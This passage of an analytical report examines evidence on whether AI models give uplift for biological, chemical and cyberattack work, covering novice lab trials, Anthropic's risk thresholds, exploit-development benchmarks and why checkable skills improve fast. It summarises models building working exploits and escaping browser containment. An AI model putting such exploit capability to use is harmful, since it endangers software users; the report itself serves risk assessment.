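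The intermediate results are more informative because more people reached those stages. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the trial's five tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This result is less decisive than it sounds because the 22 comparisons are far from independent, since someone who fails an early step usually misses the later ones too.

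When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval: 0.74 to 2.62). They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance. The most plausible reading is that AI helped modestly.

| Study | Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
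|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | 17% | 5% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Protein from bacteria, first attempt | 3 of 5 people | 1 of 5 people |
| Hong and colleagues | Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The first study and the large trial used models of roughly the same generation. The 3.4-fold gain at the computer is above the upper end of the interval for a typical task at the bench, so the models probably do help less at the bench. But the tasks and participants differed, so the ratio of the two gains is not a reliable measure of how much less.

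AISI is more positive about AI's usefulness at the bench. It reports that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used AI more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates, so there is no way to tell how novices would have done without AI. Heavier users may also have succeeded more often because they were more determined. In the large trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture.

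### A lasting barrier or a lag?

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills people can't learn from text. A beginner has to learn what healthy cells look like and how to handle them without contaminating them, and may learn this better by watching someone. The participants' judgements fit this account. Both groups in the large trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. If hands-on skill is the obstacle, a model that scores higher on written tests won't help much.

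The other explanation is that the bench results lag behind the written ones and will catch up as models improve and people learn to use them. Some details of the trial favour this view. AI was least useful in assembling DNA, where the problem was that the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A better model could correct mistakes like these even if participants' manual skills did not improve.

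Cell culture, by contrast, relies on tacit knowledge, which was supposed to make it hard. But more than half the people with only the internet managed it, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected, and it was also the task where AI helped most clearly. This casts some doubt on the idea that a lack of tacit skill held novices back.

The participants may also not have made full use of the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though models had just become good at interpreting pictures of experiments. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, thinks trials like this one may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because many people are slow to learn how to use it and others need months to build tools on top of a new model. Four new leading models came out during the trial.

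Yet the trial also made the work easier than it would be in reality. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately instead of using the result of one in the next. Even so, fewer than 7% of either group finished. Better information would have helped some of them avoid dead ends, but it probably wouldn't have enabled most of them to finish in eight weeks.

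Lag seems to explain part of the gap, particularly the errors about DNA, but the trial can't show how much. Repeating it with current models would help a great deal, now that there is a measured success rate for novices without AI to compare against. But checking answers in biology is slow and expensive, and this trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. According to the co-author's essay for METR, finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the money.

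### What newer models have shown

If the gap is mainly a lag, the 2026 models should be starting to close it. Most of the evidence on these models comes from their developers, and most of it still doesn't involve laboratory work. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work.

Anthropic's hardest automated test uses unpublished data, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. The model receives a set of RNA sequences with laboratory measurements of how well each performed, but isn't told what the measurements represent. It must predict the results for other sequences and design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had already given the task to 57 of the strongest American candidates for jobs that combine biology and machine learning. Mythos 5 predicted more accurately than 90% of them. Anthropic reports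 that in September, one of eight attempts by Mythos 5.1 beat the best human at prediction.

Anthropic also ran a planning exercise that paired biologists with PhDs with experts in using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Six biologists took part in June, three of whom worked in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team with one, and the graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this its strongest single sign that the model could substitute for rare expertise.

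The September exercise, which used the newer Mythos 5.1 and had only five teams, found the opposite result. Teams with specialists scored slightly higher, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. With so few teams, one very good biologist could produce either result. Every team had the model, so the exercise shows that generalists with AI can roughly match specialists with AI, but not how far apart they would have been without it.

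### Why uplift to experts may matter more

Someone still has to carry out a plan at the bench, so the danger depends partly on who is getting the help. Novices can gain the most relative to where they start, but they start far from being able to do serious harm. Trained scientists already have bench skills and often equipment, know which questions to ask, and can recognise a bad answer. A smaller amount of help could therefore take an expert past a dangerous threshold while a larger amount left a novice well short of it.

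Anthropic's tests support the part of this argument about bad answers. Mythos 5.1 sometimes got scale wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it guessed at quantities such as yields. Its initial plans were also optimistic, and it revised them only when someone objected. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while other users carried them forward. In its June chemistry tests, Anthropic similarly found that the model was more helpful to users with more expertise.

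Novices are a concern because there are far more of them than trained virologists, even if each one remains very unlikely to succeed. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI enlarges the pool of people who could obtain and use rare biological knowledge. AI may add less to an expert's abilities, since an expert can do much of the work without it.

Researchers have mostly studied novices, and their studies don't show whether novices or experts gain more from AI in ways that matter. Zhang and colleagues compared novices using AI, novices and experts working without it, and models working alone, but they didn't test experts using AI. The trial's co-author explains in the essay for METR that studies of experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and research with dangerous uses needs closer supervision. The co-author urges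 researchers to start testing designs for such studies now.

Anthropic's risk policy has a separate threshold for each group. The first concerns significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as past this threshold, though it says it is hard to be fully confident. The second concerns new weapons, and a model would reach it if it could replace the rare specialists whom even a well-funded team would need. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

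In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, finding that its ideas were rarely new and its strategic judgement was poor. Experts who tested the model rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it is comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and none of Anthropic's experts has yet given any model a 4. The company still limits access. Its next model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November with strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply for a version without them, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

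The case for threshold crossing is therefore weaker in biology than in software. Models can clearly provide useful information, and experts say the models save time. But the bench trials don't show novices completing dangerous work because of AI, and the restrictions are based largely on risks that developers cannot rule out.

### How little is public about chemistry

AISI's protocol study, the computer study and the two bench trials, which all compared novices with and without AI, were about biology. The automated tests that Anthropic uses to judge the risk of chemical and biological weapons are also about biology. The public evidence on chemistry is mainly AISI's question sets and the opinions of a few experts.

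In June Anthropic described a small trial in which seven chemists with PhDs worked with Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. It reported significant uplift but published no scores for the two groups. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the result considerably. The chemists who tested the model also found errors in its arithmetic and molecular notation, and it could not solve the problems of working at a larger scale.

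The expert ratings are equally weak evidence. In June, the experts rated the model's help in chemistry at or near the level of a specialist, higher than its help in biology. In September, Anthropic reported three chemists' ratings of Mythos 5.1. Two considered it about as useful as a knowledgeable colleague, and the third gave it a zero. Ratings this far apart can't establish how much the model helps chemists, let alone whether its skill in chemistry is growing faster than its general capability.

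## How general coding and reasoning skill carries over to security

A model with access to a computer can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, while its knowledge of biology has no effect until someone does the lab work. This makes it easier to look for causes in security. The simplest proposed cause is that when developers make a model better at programming and reasoning, it gets better at hacking as a by-product. Anthropic explained the April 2026 jump this way. If the explanation is right, developers can't easily build a model that programs well but hacks badly, and further progress in programming will also improve hacking.

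### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute its hacking skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to keep working towards a goal without human guidance). Each would help an attacker, who has to understand what a program does, work out how to make it misbehave, and keep testing ideas when most of them fail.

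Anthropic's clearest measurement comes from a test in which two models tried to exploit the same set of flaws in the Firefox web browser. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had found the flaws, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. It turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on the same test and got partway in another 29 attempts. Because both models started from known flaws, the test measures how well they develop exploits but not how well they find flaws.

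A broader test covers about a thousand open-source projects. The model tries to crash the software from roughly 7,000 starting points, and Anthropic grades each crash from 1 (mild) to 5 (the attacker controls what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and one crash at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and ten at level 5.

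Anthropic designed both of those tests, but the gain also appears on ExploitGym, a benchmark project led by university researchers. With two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). However, Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark.

These results leave little doubt that the gain was large, but they are much weaker evidence of its cause because they compare two finished models that differ in many ways. Testing the cause would require two versions of a model with the same exposure to security material but different amounts of general training. Anthropic instead bases its explanation on what it knows about its own training.

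### Why the same skills repair a flaw and exploit it

To repair a flaw, a programmer reads the code, works out what its author assumed, finds an input that breaks the assumption, and runs the program to confirm that it fails. An attacker follows the same steps. The programmer then changes the code so that the input does no harm, while the attacker uses the failure to gain control.

Anthropic's procedure for finding security weaknesses uses ordinary debugging skills. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the company's standard programming agent, a copy of the software and a short request to find a weakness. The model then typically read the code, identified a possible weakness, ran the program to check it, and added debugging output where it needed more information, as programmers do when they track down any bug.

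A security fix can help an attacker directly, because it shows where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A model that can work out why a fix was needed has much of the information required to attack an unpatched copy.

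Still, the overlap can't be complete, since Opus 4.6 was good at fixing flaws and almost useless at exploiting them. Exploitation has extra stages because an attacker has to get past the defences that modern software uses to limit the damage from a flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that on ExploitBench every model could trigger the known flaws it was given, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress on the next stage. Mythos Preview was the only one that could reliably break out of the browser's internal containment, and it went on to take full control of the program in 21 of 41 cases. General programming skill therefore seems to be enough to start an exploit, but completing one takes either much more of that skill or something else as well.

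### How small gains add up over a long task

A modest gain in general skill might make a model much better at hacking, because an exploit takes many steps and one failure can ruin it. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps in a row is pⁿ. A model that is 80% reliable at each step will finish a ten-step task about 11% of the time, while one that is 95% reliable will finish it about 60% of the time.

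| Steps in the task | Success at 80% per step | Success at 95% per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 5.6 |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 31 |

This arithmetic describes an idealised task and is not a finding about Mythos Preview. Real attempts don't divide into equal, independent steps, and a model can often try again after a failure. If a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time detects every failure and gets one more independent try, its success rate per step rises to 96%, and it finishes ten steps about 66% of the time. Better autonomy could therefore raise success on long tasks even if the model were no more likely to get any single step right on the first try.

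The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the improvement behind the Firefox result. Suppose each model made 500 attempts, an invented figure in line with "several hundred." The success rates would be 0.4% and 36%. If an exploit took ten steps, reliability per step would have had to rise from 58% to 90%. If it took fifty, the rise would be from 90% to 98%. The newer model would make mistakes about a quarter as often per step in the first case and a fifth as often in the second. That is a much smaller change than the ninetyfold increase in exploits, but it is still large for models released two months apart. The length of the task therefore explains part of the jump, but much of it remains unexplained.

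If all steps improved equally, the gains should be largest on tasks with the most steps, as the table's last column shows. Anthropic's crash test fits this pattern, with mild crashes roughly doubling and the most severe kind going from none to ten. The ExploitBench results fit less well. Older models got stuck at one barrier that Mythos Preview got past in more than half the cases, which looks more like a new ability at one hard step than slightly better reliability at every step. These two explanations are difficult to tell apart, because a single benchmark stage may consist of many smaller steps.

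Small gains in reliability at each step compound over any long task, so compounding can't explain why hacking in particular would improve faster. It may explain why hacking seems to improve suddenly. A draft contract with nine good clauses out of ten still saves a lawyer time, whereas an exploit that fails at the ninth of ten steps usually gives the attacker nothing. Even if a model's reliability rose at the same pace in both fields, with no concentration in hacking, users would see drafting improve gradually while hacking went from almost never working to often working.

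### Do all skills improve together?

Benchmark scores suggest that AI models' skills tend to improve together, which would make carry-over from programming to hacking less surprising. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

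Greg Burnham of Epoch AI studied the same question using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, no single combination would explain much. Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, finds that one combination explains about half the variance. Tests of science, programming, mathematics and games all count positively in it, with fairly similar weights.

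These figures are less impressive than they look, mainly because newer models tend to do better on all kinds of tests. GPT-2, from 2019, ranks below a 2025 model on practically any test, so even tests of unrelated skills will usually put the two in the same order. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will correlate for this reason alone. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and five models can easily fall into a similar order by chance. Burnham also had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which probably makes the benchmarks look somewhat more alike than they are.

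Another possibility is that the common factor measures a model's size more than any ability. Kearns (2025) tested this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using results from a public leaderboard of open models. Standard methods produced one dominant factor, as in Epoch AI's data, but it appeared to be a stand-in for model size. When Kearns included size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the new statistical model better predicted scores on tests that weren't used to fit it. On this view, models have several distinct abilities that all grow with size. Size is probably a poorer guide to the 2026 models, whose improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining.

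Almost none of these benchmarks test security, which is the biggest gap in their evidence about hacking. They show that coding, mathematics and reasoning scores rise together, but not that hacking skill rises with them. Half the variance is also unexplained, so one skill could diverge considerably from the others.

### One underlying ability, or many?

Burnham offers two explanations, "deep" and "contingent," for why a single dimension captures so much of the variation in models' scores. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all the tasks. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all of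 the abilities.

If the deep explanation is true, better models will be better hackers whether or not anyone wants them to be, but if the contingent explanation is true, someone must have trained models for hacking or for something very close to it.

Benchmark scores can barely separate the two explanations, since scores would rise together under either one. The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in the 2010s, could only play Go. But early large language models, which learned only to predict text from the web, beat specialised systems at many language tasks without being trained for those tasks.

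After removing the main dimension, Burnham finds a little evidence for the contingent explanation. The next largest pattern separates models that are good at working as agents but weak in vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" of the title. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Burnham considers this weak evidence because the pattern is barely distinguishable from noise. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material may be a better sign that abilities have to be trained one at a time, though such training could also improve other skills.

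Burnham suggests that a better test would be a benchmark of some unusual skill that no developer has trained for. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained for, so they can't tell which skills are unusual.

Anthropic's account can be right even if the deep explanation isn't true of all skills, as long as programming and hacking are similar enough that spending to improve one also greatly improves the other. In that case hacking would keep pace with software engineering, as the time horizons showed it doing up to February 2026, and both might pull ahead of skills that developers had spent less on. Hacking could then show excess growth compared with general capability even though nobody had aimed at it.

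We can check how close coding and security skills are by comparing models that have been tested on both under the same conditions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates models, published such results in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is the Chinese company behind the GLM models. The coding test, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, involves rewriting programs in another programming language. The two security tests are ExploitBench, which tests exploit skills, and a set of capture-the-flag problems.

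| Model | Rewriting software | Exploiting known flaws | Capture the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 80.1% | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Among the four models, those that are better at rewriting software are mostly better at hacking too, as we would expect if general skill carries over. But GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview at rewriting software and far behind it at exploiting flaws. GPT-5.5 is also much better than Opus 4.8 at rewriting software, yet only slightly better at exploiting flaws. Exploit development therefore seems to depend on something that the software test doesn't measure, and Anthropic's models seem to have more of it. That could be a kind of reasoning that other software tests would pick up or a result of training on security material, but four models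 are too few to tell which.

### What open-weight models can tell us

The lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones is also evidence about carry-over. If hacking skill depended only on general capability, an open-weight model that matched a four-month-old closed model in general capability would match it in hacking too, even if hacking skill rose sharply at some level of capability. A longer lag in hacking than in general capability would suggest that the closed models have something extra, such as training on security tasks, and so would favour the contingent explanation over pure carry-over.

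| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Security | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Security | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General capability | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Security | about 4 months |
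| Barry | October 2026 | Security | 6 to 7 months |

At first sight, the lag looks longer in security than in general capability. The difference was greatest in 2025, when the security lag was at least twice as long. By the middle of 2026 the difference had shrunk and the ranges nearly overlapped, possibly because open-weight developers had begun to put more work into programming and security.

CAISI's results suggest the opposite. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025 but about as good at security as one from February 2026. This comparison deserves extra weight because one evaluator measured both lags for the same model at the same time. But it covers only one model, and CAISI's overall score includes math and science tests on which all the leading models score above 90%, so small differences on those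 tests could shift the estimated overall lag by months.

The other comparisons mix evaluators, dates and methods. Barry's lag of six to seven months seems to count back from October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. If so, the model was only four to five months behind when it first appeared, close to the general lag Epoch AI found in May. The lag in general capability also depends on when it is measured. By the method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, although the model had not changed.

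The choice of starting date can also distort the measured lag. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. A lag that starts from the release of the weights would include this delay, which is unrelated to the model's hacking ability.

The choice of benchmark may matter even more. *How far behind are open models*, from the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch AI's four-month figure accordingly would give a general lag of seven or eight months, and the extra lag in security would disappear. But the correction might also apply to security tests, since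 many of them are public too.

Even if the extra lag is real, it may not come from weaker security skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short, self-contained security tasks and by nearly seven months in AISI's simulated networks. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck in the networks because it couldn't hack the next machine or because it couldn't sustain such a long task. If it couldn't sustain the task, the longer lag would support Anthropic's account, because Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's success to three general skills, including autonomy.

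The lags therefore hint that security needed something extra in 2025, and give no clear sign that it still did in 2026.

### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

The main objection to Anthropic's account is that outsiders cannot check it, because they can't inspect Mythos Preview's training data or the tasks it practised on. The claim that nobody explicitly trained the model to hack is also narrow enough to be true even if its training included a good deal of security material. A large collection of public code will contain repairs of security flaws and programmers' discussions of what went wrong. Programming exercises can involve fixing such a flaw or writing a test that triggers it. A developer could use all of this to teach programming without setting out to teach hacking.

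Carlini and colleagues answer one version of the objection, that the model simply recalled flaws from its training data. Mythos Preview found flaws that nobody had known about, so it could not have memorised them. It may still have learned general methods of attack from texts about older flaws, much as a human security researcher would.

Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The engineers did not supply the security expertise, so the model must have had it. General reasoning might let a very capable model reinvent some known techniques, but it more likely learned most of them from its training data.

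Z.ai reports a similar pattern with its model *GLM-5.3*. It says the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from training after pretraining. As Z.ai expanded that later training, security skill, which the company calls "emergent," grew faster than it expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of exploitation. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploit benchmarks, compared with a 50% improvement on Z.ai's own coding test.

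The difference between doubling and a 50% improvement is weaker evidence of excess growth than it seems, because raising reliability from 80% to 86% per step is enough to double the success rate on a ten-step task. The skill also may not have been entirely emergent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese labs are fine-tuning their open-weight models, or training them further, to make them better at security tasks. If Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, some of the model's skill came from security training rather than from general ability.

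According to Z.ai's account, the two GLM models share a base, so differences in pretraining data cannot explain why the newer one is better at hacking. The cause must lie in the later training, either because it improved programming and persistence in general or because it included security tasks. Anthropic's account doesn't break down Mythos Preview's improvement by training stage, so pretraining could have contributed there.

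Carry-over is still the most plausible explanation for the steady part of the trend, in which hacking improved alongside software engineering. The two jobs share most of their steps, and models that are good at one are usually good at the other. Carry-over is less convincing as a full explanation of April's jump, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the security trend. The jump also put it well ahead of GPT-5.5 in exploits, but not in rewriting software. Attempts to limit security skill during training could test the idea more directly than comparing benchmarks. If hacking skill comes with programming skill, those attempts should either fail or make the model a worse programmer.

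## Why skills with automatic checks improve fastest

Programming and hacking share many skills, and a computer can often check the results of both. For example, it can test whether a function returns the right output or whether an exploit works. AI developers now do a great deal of training that depends on automatic checks. If this training improves checkable skills fastest, hacking will improve quickly because its results can be checked, regardless of how dangerous it is, and harmless checkable skills should improve quickly too.

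### How a model learns from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Suppose a developer wants a model to write a short function that sorts a list of dates. The developer prepares 20 jumbled lists and the correct order for each. The model writes eight versions of the function, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A checking program runs each version on all 20 lists and gives it a reward of 1 if every output is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely, and moves on to the next task.

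*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, gives a formula for how strongly each answer counts. The result is called the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight versions pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only one version passes, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

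Training therefore needs groups that contain both successes and failures. If each of the eight versions in a group passes independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one version passes | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |

A model that passes one time in a thousand learns from fewer than one group in a hundred, while one that passes one time in ten learns from more than half. Each improvement makes the next one easier, so a skill can stay near zero for a long time and then improve quickly once the model succeeds occasionally. The table also suggests that models should learn the most from problems of medium difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on such problems gave the best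 average results on mathematics tests for all three models it studied.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced a take-off of this kind with harmless puzzles. They invented a small programming language based on a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colours on a tape. Their model failed every puzzle of one type, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with an all-or-nothing reward produced no improvement, as expected from the arithmetic. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which produced a few complete solutions. After they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

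Easier problems can serve the same purpose as partial credit. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the lengths increased in small steps, mastering one length helped the models learn the next, and they improved steadily. When the gaps between lengths were large, the models made no progress on the longer numbers for long periods, then either improved abruptly or stayed stuck.

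A sudden jump in a skill may therefore be the delayed result of training that seemed to achieve little. The jump alone does not show that a developer changed its methods or aims. However, these curves describe single training runs, and outsiders usually see only finished models.

### Wei's argument, applied to four fields

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei drew a general prediction from this kind of training. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in moments. Other tasks are much harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years.

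Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five criteria:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Someone can check a solution within seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
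- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

The criteria rest on the idea that a model learns most from many training updates, each with a clear signal. Verifiability has no unit of measurement, so "proportional" is best read as a claim about ranking: the more of these properties a field has, the sooner AI should become good at it. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI far ahead on verifiable tasks.

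Here is a rough scoring of four fields:

| Criterion | Mathematics | Ordinary programming | Software security | Bench biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed answer | High, if the problem has a definite answer | High for what a program does, lower for how well someone wrote it | High for a crash or a working exploit | Medium |
| Fast check | High | High | High for one flaw, lower for a whole network | Low: days or weeks |
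| Many checks at once | High | High | High | Low: each needs people, equipment and materials |
| Little noise | High | Medium to high, depending on the tests | High for memory errors, lower for other flaws | Low |
| Graded result | Medium | High: share of tests passed | Medium | Medium to high: many results are quantities |

Security work is easy to check automatically largely because of one type of flaw. Carlini and colleagues call memory-safety violations, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, "particularly easy to verify". An existing tool detects them while the program runs. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported 112 such flaws in Firefox, all of them were real. Other flaws are harder to check automatically. For instance, whether a website is wrong to show one customer another's records depends on what its owner meant each customer to see.

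Bench biology does worst on the criteria that most affect the number of updates. It took eight weeks to find out whether each participant in the large novice trial could finish. In that time, a single computer running one check per second could complete 4.8 million. A good plan can also fail in the lab because of a contaminated dish or clumsy handling, which makes the signal noisy.

Security and ordinary programming have similar scores, so checkability predicts that hacking will improve faster than bench biology and about as fast as programming. That matches the time horizons up to February 2026, but it doesn't explain why exploit development then jumped further than software skill.

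People can also make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests. Programming had an early advantage because programmers were already writing tests for their own use. How verifiable a field is can change, since it depends partly on how much people are willing to spend on checks.

### Did harmless fields leap too?

If checkability drives the pattern, harmless fields with good checks should have made similar leaps. Mathematics and abstract puzzle games both did.

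FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, from the same year, solved six of the 48 problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the test.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original problems and their solutions, but the early results don't suggest that this gave its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that Epoch AI keeps private.

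The puzzle games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model in an unfamiliar game without explaining the rules or the goal. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%, though people could solve every game. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% on the official setup. The next result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the perfect score in November comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

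| Model | When | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. About 30 points of the perfect score therefore depend on how the tester handles the model's memory. The standard column gives the fairer comparison over time, and even in that column the best score rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months.

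Both tests have clear right answers, and Wei expects AI to do well on tasks of this kind. ARC Prize points out that its games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Neither test involves causing harm, so a skill doesn't have to be hazardous to improve sharply.

The evidence lacks a comparison with harmless skills that are hard to check. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four criteria. A benchmark, like training, needs a quick, reliable way to mark answers. Skills such as judging a business strategy rarely have benchmarks, so if models had also improved sharply at those, few scores would show it. The general index also consists of benchmarks, so it can't easily show whether checkable skills as a group have improved faster than the rest.

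Percentage scores can exaggerate steady growth in mathematics, as they can in hacking. Under Epoch AI's scoring formula, rising from 5% to 97.6% takes a gain of about 6.65/α capability points, where α is the slope. If α were 0.3 (an invented figure), the gain would be 22 points, slightly less than the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 on the general index. The leap in mathematics could therefore be in proportion to general progress. These results are strong evidence against the idea that something about hazard drives fast progress, but only weak evidence that checkability does.

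### Does practice in one field help in another?

Verifiable rewards could explain Mythos Preview's hacking skill even if Anthropic didn't train it to hack, provided that training on ordinary programming and mathematics carries over to security. Researchers have tested whether training in one harmless field improves performance in another, mostly with small open-weight models.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on one of six fields at a time, using 3,000 problems from each. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the models trained on another field. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting the output of code rose much less unless the models trained on those tasks directly. The researchers suspect that the first three fields gained because the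 models had read so much about them in pretraining, but they didn't test this by varying the pretraining data.

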